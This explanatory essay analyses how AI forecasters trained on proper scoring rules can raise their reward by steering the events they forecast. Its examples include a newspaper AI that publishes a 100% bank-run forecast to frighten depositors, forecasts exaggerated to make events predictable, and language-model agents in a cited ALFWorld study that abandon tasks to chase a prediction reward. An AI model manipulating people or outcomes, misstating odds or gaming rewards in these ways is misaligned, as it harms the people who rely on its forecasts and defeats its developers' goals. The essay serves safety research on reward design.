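# Limiting what an AI forecaster can gain by influencing the events it forecasts

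## AI forecasters, scoring rules and the incentive to steer

A forecaster is a person or an AI system that states probabilities for future events and earns a reward that depends on what happens. For an AI system, the reward is usually a number that its developers train it to increase. Suppose a newspaper uses an AI forecaster to state the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the depositors read the newspaper. A high forecast leads some depositors to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. The AI can therefore raise its reward by judging banks better, or by publishing whichever forecast leaves the least doubt about what the depositors will do.

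Choosing a forecast for its effect on the depositors is steering, which means changing the chance of the forecast event to earn a better score or payout. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) introduced the bank example in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* to study how the standard reward formulas perform when steering is possible. Those formulas fail in that setting, although they work very well when a forecast can't influence the event.

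### Why a proper scoring rule pays for honesty

A single forecast of 20% is hard to call right or wrong, since the run either comes or doesn't. A scoring rule gets around this by turning the stated probability and the actual outcome into a reward. The most common one is the Brier score. Written as a reward it is 1 − (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and otherwise 0. (Many papers drop the 1 and the minus sign and treat (y − p)² as a penalty, which changes nothing about the incentives.)

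Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of a run is 20%, and look at what various statements would earn.

| Stated chance of a run | Reward if the run happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward, believing 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The honest statement earns the most, though only just: shading the forecast down to 10% costs a hundredth of a point. This is no accident of the numbers. If the forecaster believes q and states p, a line of algebra gives the expected reward as

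1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The last term is the penalty for misstating one's belief, and it is zero only when p equals q. Squaring the error matters because a reward of 1 − |y − p| would encourage forecasters to overstate their certainty. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% would expect 0.68 from reporting 20% and 0.80 from reporting 0%.

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters earn the highest expected reward by stating their true beliefs, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The rule is strictly proper if no other forecast earns as much in expectation. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score is log p if an event given probability p happens and log(1 − p) if it does not, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives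 a 1% probability to something that then happens scores −4.6. The score would be −6.9 for a forecast of 0.1% and minus infinity for a forecast of zero.

A forecaster's stake is how much its reward can vary with the outcome of one question. The stake never exceeds 1 under the Brier reward but has no upper limit under the logarithmic score. Developers use both rules. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the usual loss for training large language models to predict text is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

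### Where the forecast moves the event

The middle term of the formula, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It is largest at 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The usual argument for proper scoring rules treats this uncertainty as fixed. But an honest forecast earns an expected 0.75 on a coin flip and close to 1 on a near-certain event, so a forecaster who can change q can gain by making the event more predictable and then forecasting it truthfully. The Brier reward can be raised by pushing q in either direction. Moving the chance of a run from 20% down to 2% raises the expected reward to 0.98, and so does moving it up to 98%.

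In the bank example the forecast itself does the pushing. Oesterheld and colleagues suppose that if the newspaper publishes the probability p, the chance of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 3(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)/2.

The only forecasts that are exactly right under this formula are 10%, 60% and 90%. Each is a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after everyone has reacted to it. A forecast of 10% keeps most depositors calm, so the bank's chance of failure is 10%, while a forecast of 90% frightens them enough to raise that chance to 90%. A forecaster could honestly announce either, even though the bank will probably survive after the first and probably fail after the second. The Brier reward doesn't favor either forecast here, since its expected value is 0.91 for both.

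The outcome is worse if the forecaster maximises its expected reward, because it will then forecast 100%. Announcing that a run is certain makes the probability of a run 94.6%, for an expected reward of 0.946. The forecaster therefore gets a higher expected reward from a forecast that is slightly false and very bad for the bank than from a truthful 10%. The curve is invented, and real depositors may react far less. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are situations in which the only fixed point is not the forecast with the highest expected reward.

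The no-influence assumption holds very well for a hurricane's path, because the storm does not react to the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of feedback between predictions and outcomes, lists weather as a field where such feedback is less common. The assumption is less safe for the number of people who evacuate ahead of the same hurricane. A forecast that most of a county will leave may persuade some residents to go and convince others that the roads will be jammed. Inflation forecasts affect wage demands, price lists and the interest-rate decisions of central banks, which may raise rates to keep a high forecast from coming true.

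A performative prediction is one whose publication changes the chance of what it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe how such a prediction can fulfil or defeat itself. A lending forecast fulfils itself when a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra burden helps to cause a default. A hospital forecast defeats itself when a model flags a patient as likely to return, the staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. A scoring rule would give the hospital forecast a bad score because the patient did not return, even though the forecast was useful.

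A forecaster can gain from influencing people without intending to. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) includes an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task over five rounds, learning after each round what an AI had predicted they would do. The AI's method of prediction never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% as people adapted to it. This was not steering by the definition above, since nothing in the set-up altered the predictions to earn a better score. A reward based on accuracy would still have credited the AI for this increase just as it would for better insight. Developers who train on such a reward could therefore strengthen whatever habits of prediction people happen to adapt to.

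### What steering is not

Several kinds of misconduct by forecasters look similar from a distance, and they call for different remedies.

A forecaster misreports its belief if, for example, it thinks an event has a 20% chance but announces 50%. Proper scoring rules are designed to discourage this, and if the announcement doesn't affect the event, this misreport lowers the expected Brier reward by 0.09. A forecaster that steers events may never misreport, because it can make a run nearly certain and then truthfully say so. A forecaster can also do both, as in the example above, where it announced 100% when the true chance was 94.6%.

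Price manipulation requires a market, such as a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. The price serves as a rough public probability, and the traders are forecasters who receive a payout instead of a score. Suppose a trader buys enough bank-run contracts to drive the price from 20 cents to 40. If the trader is only hoping to sell to later buyers, this is price manipulation, because it moves the price without changing the event. It is steering if the trader is counting on the price to scare depositors into the run.

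Trading on inside information does not change the event, and it does not necessarily make the forecast less honest. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes trades on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, that gave away military plans. An officer who bets on a strike that commanders have already ordered profits from knowing about an event that would have happened anyway. If the officer instead brings the strike forward by a day to win the bet, that is steering, and secrecy rules would only partly address the harm.

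### AI forecasters in late 2026

Most AI forecasters are general language models with added software that leads them through searches, calculations and several drafts of an estimate. Many are trained with their forecasting score as the reward. The reward in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) is −(p − y)², which is the Brier reward without the constant. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the negative Brier score to train a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, giving it only the news articles available on each forecast date.

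Ye and colleagues replayed events whose outcomes already existed, so nothing the model did in training could have altered them. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward but trains on live questions, whose outcomes are still open when the model answers, so it lacks that guarantee. This is not evidence that any such system has steered events, and an unpublished answer about a distant election, for example, has no obvious way of reaching the voters.

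Outside training, the forecasts reach people who can act on them. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, survey applications in finance, weather, health, energy and operations, and list feedback between deployed forecasts and outcomes as a problem for future research. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes political forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of human experts. Some AI systems also trade on events. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, reports that the investing app Public now lets customers use AI agents to trade event contracts through Kalshi, an American exchange. One start-up founder told Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This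 is only one founder's account, but it illustrates how quickly a stake can outgrow the 0-to-1 range of a Brier reward.

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the strongest records in forecasting tournaments. On questions drawn from prediction platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison come from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest here, but the objection is fair. The institute itself warns that its extrapolation from the 2024 data grows less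 reliable with time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this weakness by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season. In spring 2026 it compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions, hiding the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. The bots trailed by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer season, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

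To steer events deliberately, a forecaster has to know what would happen if it published one number rather than another. This is a conditional question, and answering it is not quite the same skill as being accurate on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there still place them below top superforecasters but expect gradual improvement. Relying on this gap for protection would be unwise, since the same ability makes a forecaster useful to anyone choosing between policies.

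### Three ways to limit the stakes

A forecaster has less incentive to steer an outcome if less of its reward depends on that outcome. A reward cap limits what a forecaster can earn from one question, or from all its questions together. Clipping cuts off extreme forecasts or extreme scores at a set value. With clipping, the newspaper's AI might earn no more for announcing 100% than for announcing 95%. Ye and colleagues use a mild form of clipping when they train with the logarithmic score. They set a minimum for the probabilities, and they note that the score is then no longer exactly proper. The corresponding tool in markets is a position limit, which restricts how much one trader may hold or risk in one contract.

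For each limit, we need to find out how large the gain from steering remains and, separately, how that gain compares with the effort or expense of steering and with the reward for honest work. Suppose the newspaper divides every reward by a thousand. The advantage of forecasting a bank run at 100% instead of a truthful 10% shrinks from 0.036 to 0.000036. That would help if steering required bribing a bank clerk. But the AI can steer by printing a different number, which takes no extra effort or expense. The reward for careful research has also shrunk by the same factor, and a forecast of 100% still earns the highest reward.

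## How much a forecaster can gain by steering

The newspaper's AI in the bank example can steer only by choosing what to print. Other forecasters can influence events more directly. An engineer who forecasts whether a product will launch on time may also work on that product, and could speed it up or delay it. The gain depends on whether the engineer does this before or after giving the forecast, because a submitted forecast can't be changed. A single curve is enough to calculate the gain in either case.

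### The honest-score curve

The honest-score curve, written G(q), is the expected score of a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is q and says so. For the Brier reward it is the earlier formula without the penalty for misstating one's belief:

G(q) = 1 − q(1 − q).

For the logarithmic score it is

G(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is 0 at both ends and −0.693 in the middle.

Both curves are convex, meaning that they only bend upwards. A forecaster who states 20% whatever the true chance is gets a Brier reward of 0.36 if the event happens and 0.96 if it doesn't, so the expected score, plotted against the true chance, is a straight line between those two numbers. Every possible statement has its own line. Under a proper scoring rule the best statement is the honest one, so G(q) is the height of the highest line at q, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only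 bend upwards. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also prove the reverse, that any bounded convex curve gives a proper scoring rule, and that the rule is strictly proper if the curve has no straight stretches.

The line for a statement p touches the curve at p, so the two have the same slope there:

G′(p) = S(p,1) − S(p,0).

Here S(p,1) is the score if the event happens and S(p,0) is the score if it doesn't. The forecaster's stake after stating p is the size of the difference between these two scores. The stake is large where the honest-score curve is steep.

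### Acting before the forecast

A forecaster who moves the chance of an event from q to q′, and then honestly forecasts q′, gains G(q′) − G(q). Turning a coin flip into a certainty is worth 0.25 under the Brier reward and ln 2, or 0.693, under the logarithmic score. (The two scores use different units, so the second number being larger doesn't mean much by itself.)

Each percentage point of influence gains the forecaster more as the event gets closer to certain. Moving an event from 50% to 60% improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, while moving it from 90% to 100% improves it by 0.09. Under the logarithmic score, the same two steps gain 0.02 and 0.33. If every percentage point took the same effort, a forecaster would therefore do best either to leave the event alone or to push it as far as possible. In practice, the last few points may be the hardest to get, which would weaken the incentive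 to make the event certain.

A forecaster can gain as much by finding out an outcome as by fixing it. Suppose a forecaster at 50% does enough research to find out what will happen. Its forecast will then be 0% or 100%, correctly, and its expected Brier reward rises from 0.75 to 1. Fixing the outcome would give the same gain of 0.25. The two gains are equal from any starting point under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, because each curve has the same height at 0% and 100%. So the bend in the curve that rewards a forecaster for finding things out also rewards steering. A horizontal honest-score curve would remove the reward for steering, but it would also remove the reward for knowing more. Under an ordinary Brier or logarithmic score, a forecaster trying to raise its score would study the event or fix it, depending on which took less effort.

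### Acting after the forecast

Once the forecaster has stated p, moving the chance from q to q′ gains

(q′ − q)[S(p,1) − S(p,0)].

The bracket is 2p − 1 under the Brier score and ln(p/(1 − p)) under the logarithmic score. Suppose the engineer honestly forecasts an 80% chance of an on-time launch, then works through the weekend to make it certain. Under the Brier score, the engineer gains 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Had the engineer done the same work before forecasting, the gain would have been 0.16, because the forecast could then have been 100%. The 0.04 difference is the penalty for a forecast that is now 20 points too low. After a forecast of 50%, the engineer would gain nothing from the work, because both outcomes earn the same score.

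The logarithmic bracket has no upper limit. It is 4.6 at a forecast of 99%, 6.9 at 99.9% and 9.2 at 99.99%. However, an honest forecaster at 99% can raise the probability by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.046. An honest forecaster can gain at most about 0.28 by making the favoured outcome certain, starting from a forecast near 78%. Under Brier, the maximum is 0.125, starting from 75%.

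The unlimited stake matters when a confident forecast starts to go wrong. Suppose the engineer says 99% and then discovers a fault that would certainly delay the launch. Hiding the fault so that the product ships anyway would now gain the engineer 4.6 points under the logarithmic score, or 0.98 under Brier. The logarithmic score is in everyday use, and all of Metaculus' scores are based on it, according to the platform's *Scores FAQ*. However, a single forecaster normally cannot influence an election or an epidemic.

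A forecaster who knows they will have a chance to act can predict an outcome and then bring it about. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies this with workers who predict when they will take a photograph the next day. The example worker prefers to work by day in the sun and by night in the rain, and has no preference when it is cloudy. Daytime work is worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, while night work in the rain is worth 8. The weather forecast is 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain.

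The worker also receives a reward of up to 5 points, set by a strictly proper scoring rule, for predicting the working hours correctly. The best plan is to work by day whenever it is cloudy and to declare a 90% chance of daytime work. Here the reward only breaks a tie. If the maximum reward rises above roughly 8.5 points, the best plan is to declare 100% and work by day even when it rains. This steering involves a real loss, which the worker accepts only when the reward is large enough to make up for it.

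Oka and colleagues regard the worker's reliability as a benefit. They prove that under any strictly proper rule, the best declaration is one that the worker will then want to live up to. An electricity company, for example, would benefit from customers who use power when they said they would. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worry about the opposite case, in which a prediction market on a product launch rewards someone for sabotaging the launch. They identify the proper scoring rules that never reward actions the organiser would dislike, and find that using these rules can mean overpaying the forecasters.

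### Scores measured against an earlier forecast

Some forecasting contests and automated markets pay only for improvement. The forecaster receives their own score minus the score of an earlier forecast or market price, m. Subtracting the earlier score preserves the incentive for honesty when the forecaster can't affect the event, because nothing they say now will change m. But it greatly changes how much the forecaster can gain by steering.

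A forecaster who causes an event priced at m and forecasts it at 100% earns (1 − m)² under the Brier score and ln(1/m) under the logarithmic score. Preventing the event and forecasting 0% earns m² and ln(1/(1 − m)), respectively.

| Earlier forecast | Causing the event, Brier | Causing the event, logarithmic | Preventing the event, Brier | Preventing the event, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
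| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

A forecaster gains by far the most from steering when it causes unlikely events, and for these the gain from steering no longer matches the gain from research. Suppose a forecaster agrees that an event has a 1% chance. Finding out for certain whether it will happen would improve the expected Brier score by 0.0099, because the forecaster would usually find that it won't. Causing the event would improve the score by 0.98, or 99 times as much. Under the logarithmic score the ratio is about 82. This is worrying because many events, such as bank runs and industrial accidents, are unlikely only because people take care to prevent them.

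### When the published forecast moves the event

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that an early scoring-rule paper from 1956 explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. If the forecast does influence the event, the forecaster's choice of forecast also sets the event's probability.

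*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple model of this, called drift. The event has an underlying chance, and publishing a forecast pulls the real chance part of the way towards the forecast. With an underlying chance of 70% and an influence of 0.25, a forecast of p produces a chance of 0.25p + 0.75 × 0.7. A forecast of 70% leaves the chance at 70%, so it is a fixed point. Chan also considers audits that punish misreporting. Without audits, the Brier reward is as follows.

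| Forecast | Chance it produces | Honest score at that chance | Penalty for misstating it | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.00% | 0.7900 | 0.0000 | 0.7900 |
| 75% | 71.25% | 0.7952 | 0.0014 | 0.7938 |
| 80% | 72.50% | 0.8006 | 0.0056 | 0.7950 |
| 90% | 75.00% | 0.8125 | 0.0225 | 0.7900 |
| 100% | 77.50% | 0.8256 | 0.0506 | 0.7750 |

The best forecast is 80%, which makes the event's chance 72.5%. A small exaggeration adds very little penalty, because the penalty is the square of the error. The benefit of making the event more predictable grows in proportion to the exaggeration, so some exaggeration improves the expected score. Chan proves that, in this model, no strictly proper rule makes reporting the underlying chance the best choice, unless that chance is 0%, 50% or 100%.

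The forecaster gains only 0.005 points from this, well under 1% of the reward, but the reader gets a forecast that is 7.5 percentage points too high. The error is this large because nothing offsets even a small incentive. The problem quickly gets worse as influence grows. For the same 70% event, once influence reaches 0.375, a forecast of 100% earns the forecaster the highest expected reward.

Exaggerating helps the forecaster only if the audience follows the forecast. In Chan's other model, reversion, extreme forecasts push the event's probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who looks certain to win don't bother to vote. If the candidate's underlying chance is 70%, a forecast of 67.5% would be exactly right, but the best forecast under the Brier reward is about 65%, which makes the candidate's chance about 68%. The forecaster understates the lead so that fewer supporters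 stay home.

Sometimes no forecast is right. Boeken and colleagues describe an epidemic in which officials impose social distancing only if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens, so any forecast above 50% is too high and any other forecast is too low. A forecaster scored by the Brier reward does best by announcing 50%. It gets 0.75, and the outbreak happens.

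### Optimal and stable predictions

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem with whole models in place of single forecasts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) note that when people act on a model, they change the data it will later face. They define a model's performative risk as its average error on the data that result from its own use. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model only needs to have the lowest average error when all the models are tested on the data that result from its use.

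Their main illustration is a biased coin whose bias shifts with the prediction. With suitable numbers, it reproduces Chan's 70% example, in which the optimal prediction is 80% and the stable one is 70%. An optimal forecaster considers how a different forecast would affect the event. A forecaster that takes the event as given and tries to match it ends up at the stable prediction.

Ordinary retraining tends towards the stable prediction. Suppose a developer starts with a forecast of 50%, sees the event happen 65% of the time, and retrains the model to forecast 65%. The event then happens 68.75% of the time. Forecasting 68.75% raises the frequency to 69.7%, and with further retraining the forecasts approach 70%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the error measure is smooth and strongly curved and the data don't change too sharply in response to the model. Without any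 one of these conditions, retraining may not converge. Stability is still a central aim of the field, for example in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

Whether the optimum is desirable depends on who is using the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues want predictions with low error on the data that result, and 80% does well by that standard. Someone who reads the forecast to learn the chance of an event would prefer 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues share that reader's preference, and study which scoring rules make a self-interested forecaster report a fixed point. They prove that under a strictly proper rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. People who design safer question-answering systems are therefore interested in training methods that settle on stable forecasts.

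### How wrong the best forecast can be

The trade-off in the drift example works for any smooth scoring rule. Let influence mean the most that the event's chance can change for each unit of change in the forecast. If the forecaster raises the forecast slightly, the benefit is the influence times the stake, and the stake is the slope of G. The cost is the error already in the forecast times the curvature of G, which measures how quickly the slope changes. At the best forecast these balance, and so Oesterheld and colleagues get the bound

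error ≤ influence × slope of G ÷ curvature of G,

with the slope and curvature taken at the best forecast. In Chan's example the influence is 0.25, the slope at 80% is 0.6 and the curvature is 2. The result is 0.075, exactly the gap between 80% and 72.5%. When the influence is below 1, dividing the bound by 1 minus the influence also limits how far the forecast can be from the fixed point. Here that gives 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 0.10, the distance from 80% to 70%.

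The formula also shows that the best forecast will rarely be exactly right. The error is zero only if the influence or the slope of G is zero at that forecast. Under the Brier and logarithmic scores, the slope is zero only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the audience's reaction is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best forecast has probability zero of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% and 100%.

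The logarithmic score has an unlimited stake, but the error stays limited because the curvature grows even faster than the stake near 0% and 100%. On a yes-or-no question, the error is at most 0.22 times the influence under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.5 times under Brier. In the 70% example, the best forecast under the logarithmic score is about 77%, which makes the event's actual chance about 72%.

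For rare events, this comparison makes the logarithmic score look slightly better than it is. Take an event with an underlying chance of 1% and the same influence of 0.25. The forecast with the highest expected score is about 0.35%, while the real chance is about 0.84%. The error is only half a percentage point, but anyone buying insurance based on the forecast would set aside less than half of what they need. The Brier reward is even worse, since the forecast with the highest expected reward is 0% for an event that happens 0.75% of the time.

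Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a developer can make the error on yes-or-no questions as small as desired by changing the scoring rule, but can't do this for questions with three or more outcomes. To see how large errors on such questions might be, they simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. They drew 1,000 audience reactions at random and abandoned 52 runs that took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average error was 0.100, and a quarter had errors above 0.138. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared errors, so 0.100 is roughly the error from putting one outcome 7 percentage points too high and another 7 too low.

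The simulated audiences were very responsive. Putting 100% on one outcome led to a random set of probabilities for all five, and putting 100% on another led to an independent random set. Few real audiences react so strongly, so 0.100 is probably too high for most questions. The size of the error was less closely related to influence than to how far the fixed point was from giving all five outcomes equal chances. This fits the formula, since the slope of G is greater farther from equal chances.

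### Do forecasters prefer predictable worlds?

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, writes that an agent rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to manipulate people towards more predictable actions. This common description of the danger is correct for a yes-or-no question under the plain Brier or logarithmic score, provided the forecaster can act before forecasting. Under these scores, the expected score of an honest forecast is lowest when the event's probability is 50% and rises steadily as the probability moves towards 0% or 100%.

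Convexity alone doesn't guarantee this, because a convex curve can have its lowest point anywhere. Suppose a developer takes the Brier reward and subtracts 1 whenever the event fails to happen. The deduction doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule is still strictly proper. But the honest-score curve is now q², which is 0 when the event is impossible, 0.25 at 50% and 1 when it is certain. This forecaster would rather face a coin flip than an impossible event, even though the impossible event is perfectly predictable. Gneiting and Raftery cite an argument for such lopsided rules from the statistician Robert Winkler, who held that symmetric rules don't always reward forecasting skill properly.

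A forecaster who has already committed to a probability has an incentive to make the outcome match it, which can mean making the event less predictable. Suppose the engineer has forecast an 80% chance of a launch, and a supplier's collapse then cuts the chance to 5%. Getting it back up to 50% improves the engineer's expected Brier score by 0.27, but makes the launch much harder to predict. Scoring a forecaster on its improvement over an earlier forecast can also reward making events less predictable. If the earlier forecast was 2%, a forecaster who repeats it and leaves the event alone gains nothing, while one who raises the chance to 50% and forecasts 50% gains an expected 0.23.

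With three or more outcomes, which event counts as more predictable can depend on the scoring rule. The candidates in one election might have chances of 70%, 15% and 15%, and those in another 50%, 50% and 0%. An honest forecaster expects a higher Brier score from the first election and a higher logarithmic score from the second.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the curve is strictly convex and a forecaster can choose among several fixed points on a yes-or-no question, the highest-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest probability available. In their bank example, an honest forecast of 60% scores only 0.76, less than either of the other two fixed points.

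Which extreme the forecaster picks depends on the tilt of the curve, and a slight tilt is enough to change the result in the bank example. If the newspaper deducts 0.1 from the Brier reward whenever a run happens, the AI's best forecast drops from 100% to about 3%, and the chance of a run is then about 8%. The AI still steers the depositors and misstates the odds, but it now keeps them calm. The newspaper had to know which outcome it wanted before it could choose the right deduction.

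## Shrinking or capping the reward

Dividing every reward by a thousand caps what a forecaster can earn from one question. As the bank example showed, it doesn't change the forecast of an AI that cares only about its score. (Cutting off only the highest rewards would also cap them, but it would change the rule's shape and therefore its incentives.)

### Why scale alone changes nothing

The proof is short. Let an option be a complete plan, covering whatever the forecaster does to the event and whatever probability it then states. Write E(A) for the expected score from option A, and multiply all scores by a positive number b. The forecaster now prefers A to B when

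b × E(A) > b × E(B).

Dividing both sides by b gives E(A) > E(B), the same condition as before. The forecaster therefore ranks every pair of options the same way for any positive b, however small. This holds for any scoring rule and any method of steering, as long as the score is the forecaster's only objective.

Multiplying the score by b also leaves the error in a published forecast unchanged. The bound on this error from Oesterheld and colleagues depends on the slope of the honest-score curve divided by its curvature. The multiplication scales both by b, so b cancels. In Chan's drift example, the score-maximizing forecast stays at 80%, although the underlying chance is 70%.

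### When a smaller reward helps

Shrinking the reward can deter steering if steering has drawbacks that the score doesn't include, such as expense, effort or the risk of prison. Suppose a forecaster earns b dollars times the Brier reward and initially gives the event a 50% chance. It can do nothing, spend $9 on research that will move its belief to 80% or 20%, or spend $1,000 on steering that raises the chance of the event to 95%. It then forecasts honestly in every case.

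Doing nothing earns 0.75b, research earns 0.84b − 9, and steering earns 0.9525b − 1,000. The last column below shows what happens if steering costs only $10.

| b | Do nothing | Research for $9 | Steer for $1,000 | Steer for $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30.0 | 24.6 | −961.9 | 28.1 |
| 1,000 | 750.0 | 831.0 | −47.5 | 942.5 |
| 10,000 | 7,500.0 | 8,391.0 | 8,525.0 | 9,515.0 |

When steering is expensive, research becomes profitable once b reaches 100, and steering becomes more profitable than research at about 8,809. Between those values, the forecaster does honest research. When steering costs $10, there is no such range. Steering becomes better than doing nothing at a b of about 49, where research would still lose money, and it remains better than research at all higher values of b.

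A value of b can make research the best option only if steering costs more per point of score than research does. Research costs $9 for a gain of 0.09, or $100 per point. Steering gains 0.2025, so it has to cost more than $20.25. A large bribe to a bank clerk costs more than that, but printing a different number doesn't.

Under the Brier reward, a forecaster's stake is never more than b, so steering an event can't gain it more than b on one question. Someone who knows what the cheapest way of steering the event costs can therefore guarantee that steering loses money by setting b below that cost. The newspaper would still have to check that b is large enough to pay for research.

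### Training methods that restore the scale

During training, developers use the reward to adjust an AI model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. In the simplest training methods, dividing every reward by a thousand makes each adjustment a thousand times smaller, so the model learns everything more slowly, including how to forecast accurately.

Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes even this effect. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose four answers put the chance of an event at 20%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier rewards are 0.36, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99. After normalisation they become −1.62, −0.01, 0.65 and 0.98, and training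 makes the answers with positive values more likely. Dividing the rewards by a thousand also divides their standard deviation by a thousand, so the normalised rewards stay the same. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note this invariance, and *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) contains a proof for normalised policy gradients, the wider family to which GRPO belongs.

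Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a typical constant of 0.000001, dividing the rewards by a thousand changes the normalised rewards by less than half a percent. A developer would have to divide the original rewards by about a million before the updates shrank much.

Vojnovic and Yun show that with only two answers per group, normalisation always gives the better one +1 and the worse one −1, however much their rewards differ. This can make steering more attractive than under the original score. If the newspaper's AI is trained in a simulator where each answer has its own depositors, a forecast of 100% earns on average only 0.036 more than a forecast of 10%. But it earns the higher reward, and so gets +1 after normalisation, in 94.6% of pairings, because it scores a perfect 1 whenever the run happens.

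This is less of a risk when training on real events, because all the answers in a group are normally scored against the same outcome, and an unpublished answer can't affect that outcome.

Dividing by the standard deviation also damages honest forecasting. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) used the logarithmic score as the reward to train a language model to predict whether switching down a gene would have a strong effect on cells. With ordinary GRPO, the model's stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 29 percentage points on average. The gap was 4 points or less when they skipped the division or trained with PPO or RLOO instead. In a simpler simulation where they knew the true probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast to the lowest or highest number allowed.

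Bereket and Leskovec trace the overconfidence to a difference in how much the scores vary when the event happens and when it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's answers cluster around 70%. The scores vary more from answer to answer if the event doesn't happen, and dividing by this larger spread reduces the penalty for having been too confident. They calculate a similar bias for the Brier score, though they didn't train a model with it.

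*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest test of a small prediction reward. Wang trained language models to do chores in ALFWorld, a household simulated in text. Finishing a task earned 10 points. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned up to 0.1 points over the whole task for becoming more accurate. The model could raise this second reward by understanding the household better, or by doing things with predictable results.

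In every run that kept the prediction reward under ordinary GRPO, prediction accuracy rose to 100% and the success rate on the chores fell to about zero. A medium-sized model trained without the prediction reward succeeded 49.5% of the time. Success still ended at 1% or less when the prediction reward was cut to a tenth of its original size. Early in training, all the attempts at a task often failed, so even the smaller prediction reward supplied most of the variation in reward within a group. GRPO then scaled that variation up to full size.

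When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%, compared with 52.6% in a run that also had no prediction reward. The 0.1-point reward was now nearly harmless, but it no longer did any measurable good. Runs with PPO and RLOO didn't collapse either. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run with one family of models, but the same cause explains the failures at three model sizes.

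Wang also tried gradually lowering the prediction reward to zero. Success began to decline while the reward was still at about two-thirds of its starting value, and it didn't recover in the last 30 or so steps, when almost none of the reward was left. A faster reduction, completed before the decline would have begun, kept success at about 40%. So it may be too late to shrink the reward once the model has learned to seek predictable situations.

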